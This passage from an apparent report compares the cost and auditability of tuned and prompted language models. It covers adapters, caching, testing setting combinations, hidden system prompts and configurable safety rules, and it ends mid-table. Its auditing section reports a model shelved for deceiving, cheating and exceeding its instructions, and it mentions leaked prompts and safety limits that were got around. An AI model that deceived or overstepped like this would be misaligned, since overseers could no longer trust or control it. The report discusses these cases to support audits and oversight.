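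A provider that trains one model to accept preference weights also pays for preparation, but only once for all its customers. Preparing a 7-billion-parameter model with MAESTRO took about nine hours of A100 time, which would cost $27.

### Why servers need many requests

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. With a single request, the processor spends most of its time reading rather than calculating. If it handles a hundred requests together, which engineers call batching, it can read the parameters once and use them for all hundred.

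The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fills 16 gigabytes. A processor that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 4 milliseconds to read it for each token, so one user can get at most about 250 tokens a second. Each request also has a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which takes up about 0.16 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens according to Chen and colleagues. Serving a hundred requests of that length together adds another 16 gigabytes to read, which doubles the time for each step. But each step now produces a hundred tokens, so output rises to 12,500 tokens a second, and the rent per million tokens falls from $3.33 to about 7 cents. This calculation counts only the time spent reading from memory, so real servers are slower.

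A model must handle tens to hundreds of requests at once to make full use of a processor while writing. When it reads a prompt, a single request can keep the processor busy because the model works on all the prompt's tokens at once. The bank's model reads 1,000 tokens for every ten it writes, so its sorting depends less on batching than the hospital's letters do.

Suppose the hospital produces 400 letters a day, each 1,500 tokens long, with its own tuned Llama on a rented processor. Writing them one after another takes 40 minutes, and the processor sits idle for the other 23 hours of the day. The rent is $72 a day, or $120 per million tokens. The same output from GPT-6 Luna would cost 30 cents. The hospital could rent the processor for only an hour each night, but then patients going home in the afternoon would leave without their letters. A provider can fill the processor's idle time with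 other hospitals' requests, as long as they all use the same base model.

### Memory for a hundred customers

Separate models and adapters need very different amounts of memory. For N customers,

separate models = N × base

adapters = base + N × adapter

The table applies these formulas to 100 customers, using Chen and colleagues' sizes for adapters of rank 64. All figures are in gigabytes.

| Base model | One copy of the base | One adapter | 100 separate models | One base and 100 adapters |
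|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 16 | 0.21 | 1,600 | 37 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 140 | 1.05 | 14,000 | 245 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40 | 1.58 | 4,000 | 198 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 60 | 6.18 | 6,000 | 678 |

Adapters cut the memory 57-fold for the larger Llama but only about ninefold for Qwen3. Like many recent open-weight models, the two at the bottom of the table use a design called mixture of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many small networks and each token passes through only a few of them. An adapter for such a model may need its own pair of matrices for every expert, and Qwen3 has 128 experts in each layer. Its adapter is about 10% of the size of the base, well above the usual 1% to 2%. A provider can keep the adapters small by lowering their rank or not adapting the experts, but the adapters can then learn less.

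### Different adapters in one batch

Early systems ran each request's adapter as a separate operation, which wasted much of the benefit of batching. Punica, a research system published in 2024, groups the requests in a batch by adapter, then calculates xAB for all the groups in one operation. S-LoRA, from the same year, keeps thousands of adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies each one to the graphics processor when a request uses it. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, now combines both ideas.

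This works well until customers want more adapters at once than the processor can hold. Chen and colleagues tested 256 adapters on four copies of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. When only a small share of the adapters fitted in memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for a first token, against a target of 0.25 seconds. The processors were also underused because a request could not join a batch until its adapter had loaded.

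Their solution, InfiniLoRA, puts the adapters on separate machines. The base model's machine sends x over the network and calculates xW while the adapter machine calculates xAB and sends it back. Because the two calculations overlap, the transfer adds little delay. Chen and colleagues report that it handled up to three times as many requests within the same time limits. However, it needs very fast connections between machines, and if one fails, an engineer has to restart or reconfigure the system.

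Another solution is to use smaller adapters. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026) extends vLLM to run LoRA and four other kinds of adapter in the same batch, including two that store only a few megabytes per customer. With those two, a single 48-gigabyte processor served 1,024 simulated customers at six requests a second in total, or about one request per customer every three minutes, while meeting its time limits at least 90% of the time. Mixing kinds of adapter took 5% to 17% more time per token than running LoRA alone on this processor, but up to 89% more on an A100.

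### How much adapters slow a server

Chudoba and colleagues measured how much adapters slow a model down. They ran 16 requests at a time in vLLM, with one adapter or eight, and compared the tokens per second with those of the same model without adapters. The V100 is an older processor than the A100.

| Model | One adapter, A100 | Eight adapters, A100 | One adapter, V100 | Eight adapters, V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
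| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B, compressed | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A token costs about twice as much to produce at 0.49 of the normal speed, and ten times as much at 0.10. A provider with old processors could lose most of what it saved by sharing a base model.

Better software could probably reduce this slowdown. Walker and Baraniuk calculate that for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reading 16 small LoRA adapters should take about 2 milliseconds per step. Without adapters, the model takes roughly 27 to 31 milliseconds per step, so the reading alone would slow it by only about 7%. Much of the slowdown that Chudoba and colleagues measured may therefore come from the fixed time it takes to start many small operations, which matters most when the base model is small and fast.

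They had a reason to highlight LoRA's slowness, because they were proposing an alternative. Their method trains a picture that is attached to every prompt and changes how the model handles the text. The model kept 86% to 94% of its normal speed, even with eight different pictures, and was often about as accurate as with LoRA. But a picture trained for one model did not work on another, even one from the same family.

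Adapters can also slow one another down. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which, among the slowest requests, customers with a rank-8 adapter waited up to 84% longer for a first token when they shared a server with a rank-128 adapter. The software sizes its calculations for the largest adapter in the batch, so if the studio's adapter is large and the hospital's is small, sharing a batch slows the hospital's service. Grouping adapters of similar rank on the same servers reduces the problem.

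A merged adapter causes no slowdown, since its parameters are part of the base, but the merged model can't share a batch with other customers' requests, so it needs enough traffic of its own to keep a machine busy. Jaiswal and colleagues examined a week of traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company that runs more than a thousand adapters. For one popular base model, the five busiest adapters received over 70% of the requests, while each of the others received well under 1%. A provider with such traffic could merge each of the five busiest into its own copy of the base and keep the rest as adapters on a shared one.

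### Long prompts and caching

A steered model avoids the adapter penalty, but its instructions also take up memory. On the larger Llama 3, a prompt of about 3,500 tokens uses as much memory as a rank-64 adapter. On Qwen3 30B-A3B, which has large adapters and a small KV cache, the prompt would need about 70,000 tokens to do so. One copy of an adapter can also serve any number of the customer's requests at once, while a simple server stores a separate copy of the prompt's KV cache for each request.

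Prompt caching removes much of this repetition. The stored results for a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so if every request starts with the same 900 tokens, the server can process them once and reuse the results. The bank therefore has to put its fixed rules first and the customer's message last. A change near the beginning, such as a new date, forces the server to recalculate everything after it.

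Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens and will cache a prompt as short as the bank's. The 900 repeated tokens in each of the bank's three million requests would cost $27 a month instead of $270, and the bank's total bill for GPT-6 Luna would fall from $315 to $72. Tuning the rules into the model could then save at most $27 a month. Caching weakens one of the main financial arguments for tuning, and it doesn't require the bank to collect training examples.

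Cached text still takes some computation to use. The model refers back to it while writing each new token, so a very long prompt slows down a long answer. Retrieved documents benefit less from caching than fixed rules do, because they differ from one request to the next.

### Testing

The hospital has to test its letters whether it writes a prompt or trains an adapter. If doctors review 500 letters for five minutes each, the test costs about $4,200. Training an adapter costs more to test, because training on letters can damage skills and safeguards that the provider tested in the base model, and these need to be tested again. If a broad set of tests costs $2,000 to run, a provider with a hundred adapters has to pay $200,000 or leave some of them untested. Outside audits would add to that cost.

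*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell considerably, but the price of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that this is because reasoning models become more accurate as they use more computation on each question, so measuring their best performance means paying for long answers. A small tuned model that answers immediately should cost much less to test, but the doctors who check its letters would take just as long.

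The table adds up these costs for the hospital's first year. Each request to the prompted model contains 10,000 tokens of instructions, drug list and patient notes, and each request to the tuned model contains 5,000. The prices are the list prices given earlier for GPT-6 Luna and Inkling 2 Small, without caching discounts. The test is the doctors' review of 500 letters.

| Cost in the first year | Prompted GPT-6 Luna | Adapter on a shared Inkling 2 Small | Tuned 8B Llama on its own processor |
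|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | $4,000 | $16,700 | $16,700 |
| Serving | $256 | $438 | $26,280 |
| Testing | $4,200 | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| Total | About $8,500 | About $21,300 | About $47,200 |

The price per token hardly matters for a customer this small when it shares a model. Staff time is almost the whole cost of the first two arrangements, and an idle machine is more than half the cost of the third.

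### When the base model changes

tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain*, a post on a personal blog, compares a tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software. When the original changes, the owner of the copy can redo the changes on the new version, keep using the old one, or give up the private version. The post argues that companies budget for making a tuned model and forget the cost of keeping it.

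Retirement dates can determine whether a company tunes a hosted model. According to tianpan.co, Microsoft's Azure cloud guarantees a generally available model for at least twelve months and may give only 60 days' notice before retiring it. A tuning project can take three to six months, so up to half of the guaranteed period may pass before the tuned model is in use. OpenAI's notice periods can be similarly short. A company that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model has no such deadline, but if it never changes the base model, it misses the improvements in newer ones.

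Retraining may cost less than the blog implies if the hospital has kept its examples. It would cost about $5,000 to reuse the thousand checked letters, including a few dollars for training, a day of an engineer's time and $4,200 to repeat the test. Moving a prompt to a new model takes similar editing and testing. The difference between the two grows if the hospital has lost its examples, which tianpan.co describes as common, or if its rules have changed so much that doctors must check the letters again.

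It is harder to decide whether the tuned model is still worth keeping. tianpan.co recommends comparing it with the newest general model, well prompted, rather than with the old base model. In its example, tuning adds 15 points of accuracy over last year's model but only three over this year's. The company should stop tuning when maintaining the tuned model costs more per year than its remaining advantage is worth.

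### How much use pays for tuning

A company that tunes a model to save on tokens recovers its money at

volume = fixed cost ÷ saving per token

The saving is the price of the rented model minus the full cost of running the tuned one. At a saving of $5 per million tokens, Thomson Reuters would need to process 90 billion tokens to recover the $450,000 cost of its final training run, and 8 trillion to recover the $40 million cost of the whole project. The next table varies the saving and the number of months before the company has to replace the model.

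| Saving per million tokens | Tokens to recover $450,000 | Per month over 6 months | Per month over 2 years | Tokens to recover $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 900 billion | 150 billion | 37.5 billion | 80 trillion |
| $1 | 450 billion | 75 billion | 18.8 billion | 40 trillion |
| $5 | 90 billion | 15 billion | 3.8 billion | 8 trillion |
| $10 | 45 billion | 7.5 billion | 1.9 billion | 4 trillion |

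A large software supplier could reach these volumes. A single Thomson Reuters document review can require a million answers. If each answer uses 2,000 tokens, a review uses 2 billion. At $5 per million tokens, 45 such reviews would repay the final run, and 4,000 would repay the project. The bank uses about 3 billion tokens a month, so it would take two and a half years to reach 90 billion.

The bank couldn't save $5 per million anyway, because even Luna's output tokens cost only a tenth of that. A company can't save more than it would have paid to rent a model, so a saving of $5 per million is realistic only when that model is expensive. The hospital couldn't recover $16,700 by replacing a Luna bill of $256 a year, however cheap its tuned model was to run.

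Even then, the saving comes from tuning only if a cheap general model isn't good enough without it, because anyone using Vercel's gateway in August could already buy open-weight tokens for about an eighth of the closed-model price.

Better accuracy can save much more money than using fewer tokens. Suppose redirecting a misrouted message takes $2 of staff time at the bank. If tuning raised accuracy by one percentage point, 30,000 more messages would reach the right team each month, saving the bank $60,000. That would repay even a $450,000 project in under eight months. At the hospital, a one-point gain would mean 1,460 fewer faulty letters a year. If a doctor takes five minutes to correct each one, the hospital would save about $12,200 a year and cover the adapter's extra cost over a prompt in a little more than a year.

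### Whether to wait for lower prices

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a given benchmark score from AI has been falling 13-fold a year. Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years (summarized in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

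The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. A company that tunes a small model to copy a large model's newest abilities may therefore save a lot at first, but that saving is also likely to shrink fastest.

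Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. That price did not fall in the last six months of the period. Prices of models that stayed on sale fell by about 7% a year.

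The estimates differ partly because Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages over cheap and expensive models. Zhu also measures the price per token, whereas Epoch measures the cost of answering a question, which falls further if newer models need fewer tokens. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task. That result doesn't refute Epoch's, because it relies on token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and includes few of the cheapest models. Neither estimate covers discounts from list prices or measures the cost of discharge letters.

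Both estimates imply that customers benefit from the decline mainly by moving to new models. This favors prompts, which are easier to move than adapters.

Suppose a company can rent a model for $6 per million tokens or run its own tuned model for $1. If the rented price falls 13-fold a year and the company's own costs stay the same, renting becomes cheaper after about eight months. It takes 14 months at the 4.7-fold rate for older abilities, and three and a half years at Zhu's 40% a year. A company that expects to use one tuned model for two years is therefore counting on prices for its kind of work falling more slowly than they do in Epoch's figures.

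The company's own costs may also fall, because better chips and serving software make tuned models cheaper to run, and a newer small base model may do the same work with fewer parameters. If the tuned model gets cheaper at the same rate as the rented one, it stays at a sixth of the price, but the saving in dollars shrinks. If the saving starts at $5 per million tokens, the company needs to process 7.5 billion tokens a month to recover $450,000 within a year at constant prices, 9.4 billion if prices fall 40% over the year, and 18.8 billion if they fall 13-fold. It may also have to retrain on new base models to keep up, which adds to the amount it has to recover.

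Falling prices are a good reason to avoid a tuning project that takes several years to pay off, but not always a reason to wait. If a $450,000 project will cost half as much next year, waiting saves $225,000, but the company loses whatever the tuned model would have earned in the meantime. If one point of accuracy is worth $60,000 a month to the bank, that loss exceeds the saving within four months. A company whose only gain is a lower token bill can usually wait, and by next year it may find a general model that does the job for less.

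## Auditing one model with many settings

If most deployments use a few steerable models, auditors have only a few sets of weights to examine, and each test benefits many people. But a hospital, a bank and a studio each give the model different instructions, and testing the model as the developer released it may not show how it behaves under those instructions.

### One decision for every user

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28, it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. People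 had expected it to improve on GPT-6 Astra especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Exceeding instructions does the most harm in that kind of work.

A single decision kept the model from reaching any customer, so the hospital didn't have to discover the fault and nobody had to recall a product. If each customer had trained its own version, each would have had to make that decision for itself.

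But the decision covered only one set of weights. OpenAI sells smaller GPT-6.1 models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it to customers, though Jain said OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too. And OpenAI built the model, ran the tests and judged the results, so the public depended on its willingness to give up a launch.

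Corrections reach everyone just as quickly. When GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI could reduce the problem for all ChatGPT users by rewriting one system prompt. Faults spread the same way. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, adopted racist personas, and the company blamed unauthorized changes to its system prompt, according to Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*

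### Testing a million combinations

Suppose a provider offers 20 settings that customers can switch on or off, such as "allow graphic violence" or "act without asking for confirmation". The settings can be combined in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways, and the default is one of them.

If an auditor asked 1,000 questions under each combination, the model would have to write about a billion answers. With 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per question, this would cost about $210,000 at GPT-6 Luna's prices, which a large provider could afford. But ten more settings would multiply the cost by 1,024, to about $215 million. System prompts are even harder to test exhaustively, because customers can write anything in them.

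Even trivial differences between prompts can change test results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI tests go wrong, cites an experiment in which reformatting the prompt changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points. These models are old, and the experiment measured ability rather than safety. The results are a reason to test safety under several prompts, but they don't show that safety varies as much.

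Auditors can't test every combination, but they can test a random sample. If 1% of the combinations failed a test, the chance of missing them all in 300 random picks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an auditor who tries 300 and finds no failures can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% would fail. But about 10,000 combinations could still fail, and the sample has only a 0.03% chance of including any particular one. Sampling combinations in proportion to how often customers use them is more useful, because the 1% limit then applies to the share of actual use that is at risk.

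Testing carefully chosen combinations can find settings that interact badly more effectively than testing random ones. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to test every pair among the 20 settings in all four ways (both on, both off, or either one on alone), but they won't cover every on/off combination of three settings.

An auditor can also search for the worst case. A simple search starts from the default, flips each setting in turn, keeps the change that does the most harm and repeats. Ten rounds take at most 200 tests. If the search finds a failure, the provider can fix it or forbid that combination. Finding nothing is only weak evidence of safety, because the search could miss a fault that appears when three settings are on together but none does harm alone. The auditor could use forecasts of side effects, such as those of Ong and colleagues, to choose where to start.

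The strongest assurance comes from limiting what customers may choose. If the provider offers 12 approved combinations, an auditor can test every one of them on the same 1,000 questions with only 12,000 answers. The results cover only the questions asked, and they hold only if the customer can't undo the settings by writing a system prompt. The hospital would also have to use whichever of the 12 came closest to its needs. A provider could reasonably offer approved combinations for risky settings, leave harmless ones free, and use sampling and worst-case search on the rest.

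The auditor's own settings can distort the comparison. Many audits use a second model to judge whether each answer is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 prompts and found that the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its structure could move the rate by 20 points. If one auditor tests the hospital's settings and another tests the bank's, a ten-point difference may therefore come from the judges.

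### Hidden instructions

An auditor can't test a system prompt until someone reveals it. The model's developer can write one, and the company that builds a product on the model can add another. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each company sees only its own instructions, while users usually see none. If the hospital's assistant starts treating some patients worse, the hospital may not be able to tell whether its own prompt is responsible.

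They tested how much such instructions matter by telling six commercial models from 2024, in either the system prompt or the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as Christians or socialists. Each model then described all 50 groups, and another program scored how negative each description was. For each group, the researchers took the gap between its most and least negative scores across users, then averaged the gaps.

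On five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and almost zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but it described centrists' views neutrally when the identity was in the user's message.

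Decisions also changed depending on where the information about the user appeared. In one of 40 tests on allocating scarce resources, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said this directly. It also answered in slang in the system prompt case.

Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to where the information appeared, but the wording also differed. The system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message did not. Some of the bias may therefore come from that instruction. Either way, a user who could see only the answer would not know what had shaped it, so the experiment supports the researchers' call to include system prompts in audits.

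Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, and some tell the model not to reveal them. They have good reasons, such as protecting their designs and making it harder for attackers to get around the rules. Others publish part of the text. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives the core prompt for its Claude apps, in a version used in some chats with web search turned off. That prompt doesn't apply when companies use Claude through their own software, so a patient couldn't learn from it what the hospital had written.

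The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In September he found that they also omit instructions for particular features, such as ending a conversation, though he relied partly on Claude's account of its prompt.

In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models to try to measure what is missing from the published ones.

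| Average of five Claude prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

For four of the five models, the leaked text contained between 76% and 94% of the published wording. A reader of the published version therefore sees most of the general rules for behavior but little about what the model may do with its tools. Safety takes up a smaller share of the full prompts but more words, about 1,800 (8.9% of 20,215) compared with about 1,060 in the published version. Nobody has verified the leaked texts, and the software that sorted the passages by topic was right in only 35 of 48 checks.

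When prompts become public, reviewers can look for instructions that work against users. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 88 commercial products, using leaked and published prompts. A language model proposed problem passages, trained people checked them, and three experts had to agree before a passage counted as problematic. At least one such passage appeared in 38.6% of the products. One prompt told the model never to say it was an AI, and another told it to assume a command had succeeded if no output appeared. Almost every product also had instructions that protected users, but only 23.9% had them in all eight areas reviewed, including privacy, truthfulness and unsafe requests.

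These counts cover only the instructions models receive, and a model's behavior may differ from its instructions. A model may refuse unsafe requests because of its training even if its prompt has no rule about them, or it may break protective rules that its prompt spells out at length. Reviewing prompts can show that a company asked for something improper, but an auditor has to run the model to find out whether it complied.

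Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent reviewers, who would keep them confidential and publish only whether the prompts passed. This would protect trade secrets, but companies can edit a prompt far more easily than retrain a model. In the week after July 9, 2025, xAI deleted an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, added a similar one three days later, and then told Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI's founder. A certificate issued on July 10 would have been out of date by July 12. Reviewers would need a record of every change and would need to review any that affected safety.

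xAI publishes Grok's prompts, which is why outsiders could follow these edits. Users would like more of this. Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed 109 of them and found overwhelming support for transparency about system prompts. They also report that some governments require AI vendors to disclose system prompts to show compliance. An auditor with legal access could see what the public can't, including the combined text that reaches the model after every company has added its part.

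### When safety rules become settings

Some customers need the model to relax its safety rules. The studio's villains have to threaten people, and a prosecutor may need to discuss why an attacker chose victims of one race. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) proposed training one model to follow a "safety config", a written description of what a customer permits and forbids. The config goes in the system prompt, so the provider can change it without retraining. One example config, for a game company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

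To train such a model, they sorted risky requests into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. A config can permit or forbid each category, which gives 256 combinations, and ten ways of wording them gave 2,560 configs. They paired requests with configs and generated several answers to each. Every answer then received penalties:

- a small one for each permitted risk it contained,
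- a medium one for failing to address the request,
- a large one for each forbidden risk.

The model learned from about 122,000 pairs to prefer answers with lower penalties. In effect, it learned to include violence when the config allowed it and the request needed it, and to leave it out otherwise.

Their main score is an answer's helpfulness, rated from 0 to 1, made negative if the answer violates the config. A very helpful answer might score 0.9, or −0.9 under a config that forbids it, and a refusal scores 0. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on configs like those it was trained on.

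| Method | Score | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no extra training | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| The same, with five worked examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained to follow configs | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Trained, and checks its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

Training more than doubled both the score and the share of forbidden answers. The trained model gave 28.3 more useful, permitted answers per hundred requests and 3.2 more forbidden ones, so it is better only if one forbidden answer does less harm than about nine useful answers do good. The studio might accept that trade-off for stray gore in a draft script, but a provider shouldn't accept it for instructions on making weapons.

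The model did worse on configs involving three risk categories left out of its training, where it scored 0.293 and 8.0% of its answers were forbidden. In a separate test on 200 requests written by specialists, human judges found 77% of its answers helpful and permitted and 8% helpful but forbidden.

The model averaged 98.7% on four general safety tests both before and after this training. An auditor who ran only those tests, on the default settings, would not have noticed that customers could now change the model's rules.

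Under Zhang and colleagues' proposal, an authorized person at the studio, such as a safety expert, would submit a config, the provider would review and perhaps amend it, and players would get only the finished product. This limits the permitted settings, but the reviewer has to judge a page of prose, and reading it won't reveal every way the model might misapply it, so the provider should also test the model with the config in place.

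Later work has moved some of the adjustable rules into a separate checker. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of open-weight models that read a developer's written policy and judge whether a piece of text breaks it. The last row of the table suggests that checking helps. When the trained model reviewed its own answers, forbidden answers fell from 5.2% to 3.0%, though it also gave fewer useful ones. A separate checker may also catch errors that the model would miss in its own answers.

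Companies already adjust safety rules without such training. Lin and colleagues found a prompt that let users override the model's default behavior at any time, and another that removed all limits on violent sexual fiction. They also report that a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers who had rewritten system prompts to get around the ethical limits of a companion app. People who control a setting can therefore be legally responsible for its effects.

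A sensible rule for dividing that control is that nobody should be able to switch off a protection that exists for somebody else's benefit.

| Setting | Who should control it |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons that could kill many people | Nobody; the provider should block it everywhere |
| Admitting to being an AI, or directing a suicidal user to help | The provider sets a minimum, which customers can raise but not lower |
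| Graphic violence in the studio's game | The studio, after the provider reviews its request |
| The ban on investment advice | The bank |
| Length, tone and reading level | The user, within limits the customer sets |

The first two rows should not depend on the system prompt alone, because even the best model in the conflict tests sometimes obeyed a user who contradicted that prompt. For the worst dangers, the provider needs protections that no instruction can change, such as training the model to refuse and running separate filters.

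### Concentrated power

Under this arrangement, a few providers decide which settings exist and who may use them, and they can change those decisions later. Neumann, Pi and Singh describe how Anthropic's prompts for Claude first permitted some sexual or violent fiction but within months prohibited graphic examples. Those prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so the studio could have continued as before if it used Claude through its own software. A change to the model's training would have affected the studio in either case.

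Governments can also influence many users through a few suppliers. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells US agencies how to carry out an executive order requiring the language models they buy to be free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". A provider with one model might meet such a demand by retraining it for everyone. If the model is steerable, the provider could instead write a system prompt for the government and leave other customers' versions unchanged. But if prompts stay secret, the other customers can't check which it did.

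### Shared mistakes

Customers who share a model may also make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that this can leave everybody worse off even when the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces.

For example, two companies each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one excellent and two ordinary. They choose in random order, and the second company picks from those who are left. Each company's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, while an AI model available to both does so 70% of the time. The rest of each ranking is random. The table gives a company's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

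| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Company uses the AI model | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each company does better with the model whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, down from 44% when they used their own recruiters. When the first company overlooks the excellent applicant, the second hires the applicant 70% of the time if it has its own recruiter, but only 50% of the time if it uses the same ranking.

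Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen with recruiters of any given accuracy, under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong. But in this example, both companies gain from sharing the model once it is right more than 76% of the time. Their argument is therefore strongest against a shared model that is only slightly better than the alternatives.

Applicants can lose even when the companies gain. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject 0.2⁵ of these applicants, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one model in the same way, they make the same errors, and all five reject 2,000 in 10,000. An audit of any single employer would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

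Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this by dividing the actual share of people rejected everywhere by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the example, the ratio is 625. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than they would by chance. Results for systems that shared a base model were mixed, and depended heavily on how the developers had adapted it.

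Using several providers may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Some of this correlation could come from misleading questions that would fool any capable reader, but an applicant wrongly rejected by one model could still be rejected by the others for the same reason.

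Steering can restore some diversity. If one employer tells the model to value sales experience and another asks for careful analysis, they will reject different people. The transplant example also shows that a system prompt can change how a model ranks the same cases, although that change was arbitrary and made the ranking no fairer. But steering mostly changes what a model looks for and is less likely to correct its misinterpretations. If the model doesn't recognize a foreign qualification, it may undervalue that qualification under every employer's instructions.

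Making only some of the errors independent still leaves a large problem. Suppose five employers use the same model, and each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. Half of those errors come from a blind spot in the model that affects the same people everywhere, while different instructions make the rest independent. All five employers would still reject about 1,000 of every 10,000 qualified applicants. That is half as many as if all the errors were shared, but over 300 times as many as if all were independent.

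An auditor can test for this by running the same applications under each employer's actual instructions and counting how many fail under all of them. The provider of a shared model is well placed to help because all five sets of instructions pass through its machines, though it would need the employers' permission to use the instructions. Finding the blind spot would also be more useful than usual, since one correction to the model could help applicants at all five companies.

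## Auditing many tuned models

If every customer runs its own tuned model, a fault in a hospital's version harms only that hospital's patients, and the hospital can withdraw it without affecting other customers. But an auditor must then examine many sets of weights, and no single decision can keep a fault from reaching the public. The amount of extra work depends on whether test results for the base model still hold after tuning.

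### Testing a model for one job

A model with one job is easier to test because the auditor knows what people will ask of it. The bank's sorter returns one of about twenty labels. An auditor can take several thousand real messages, have staff label them, and count the model's errors, with a separate count for rare categories where errors do more harm, such as bereavement. If the bank's software lets only those labels through, the model can't give anyone investment advice or instructions for a weapon, even if it has learned how to.

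Discharge letters are harder to test because they are free text, but they still cover a limited range. If doctors read 3,000 letters picked at random from real use and find no dangerous mistake, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than one letter in a thousand contains such a mistake. The result holds only while the job stays the same, so a new ward with different patients would need a new test.

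Drexler's safety argument relies on this kind of testing, but a model used for only one task may still be able to do many others. The hospital's tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama can probably still write code, and anyone who can type a free-form request may be able to make it do so. The gain in safety therefore comes mostly from using small models and restricting their inputs and outputs, and a company can do both without tuning.

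### Whether the base model's audit carries over

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They tuned two chat models on datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst score.

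| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
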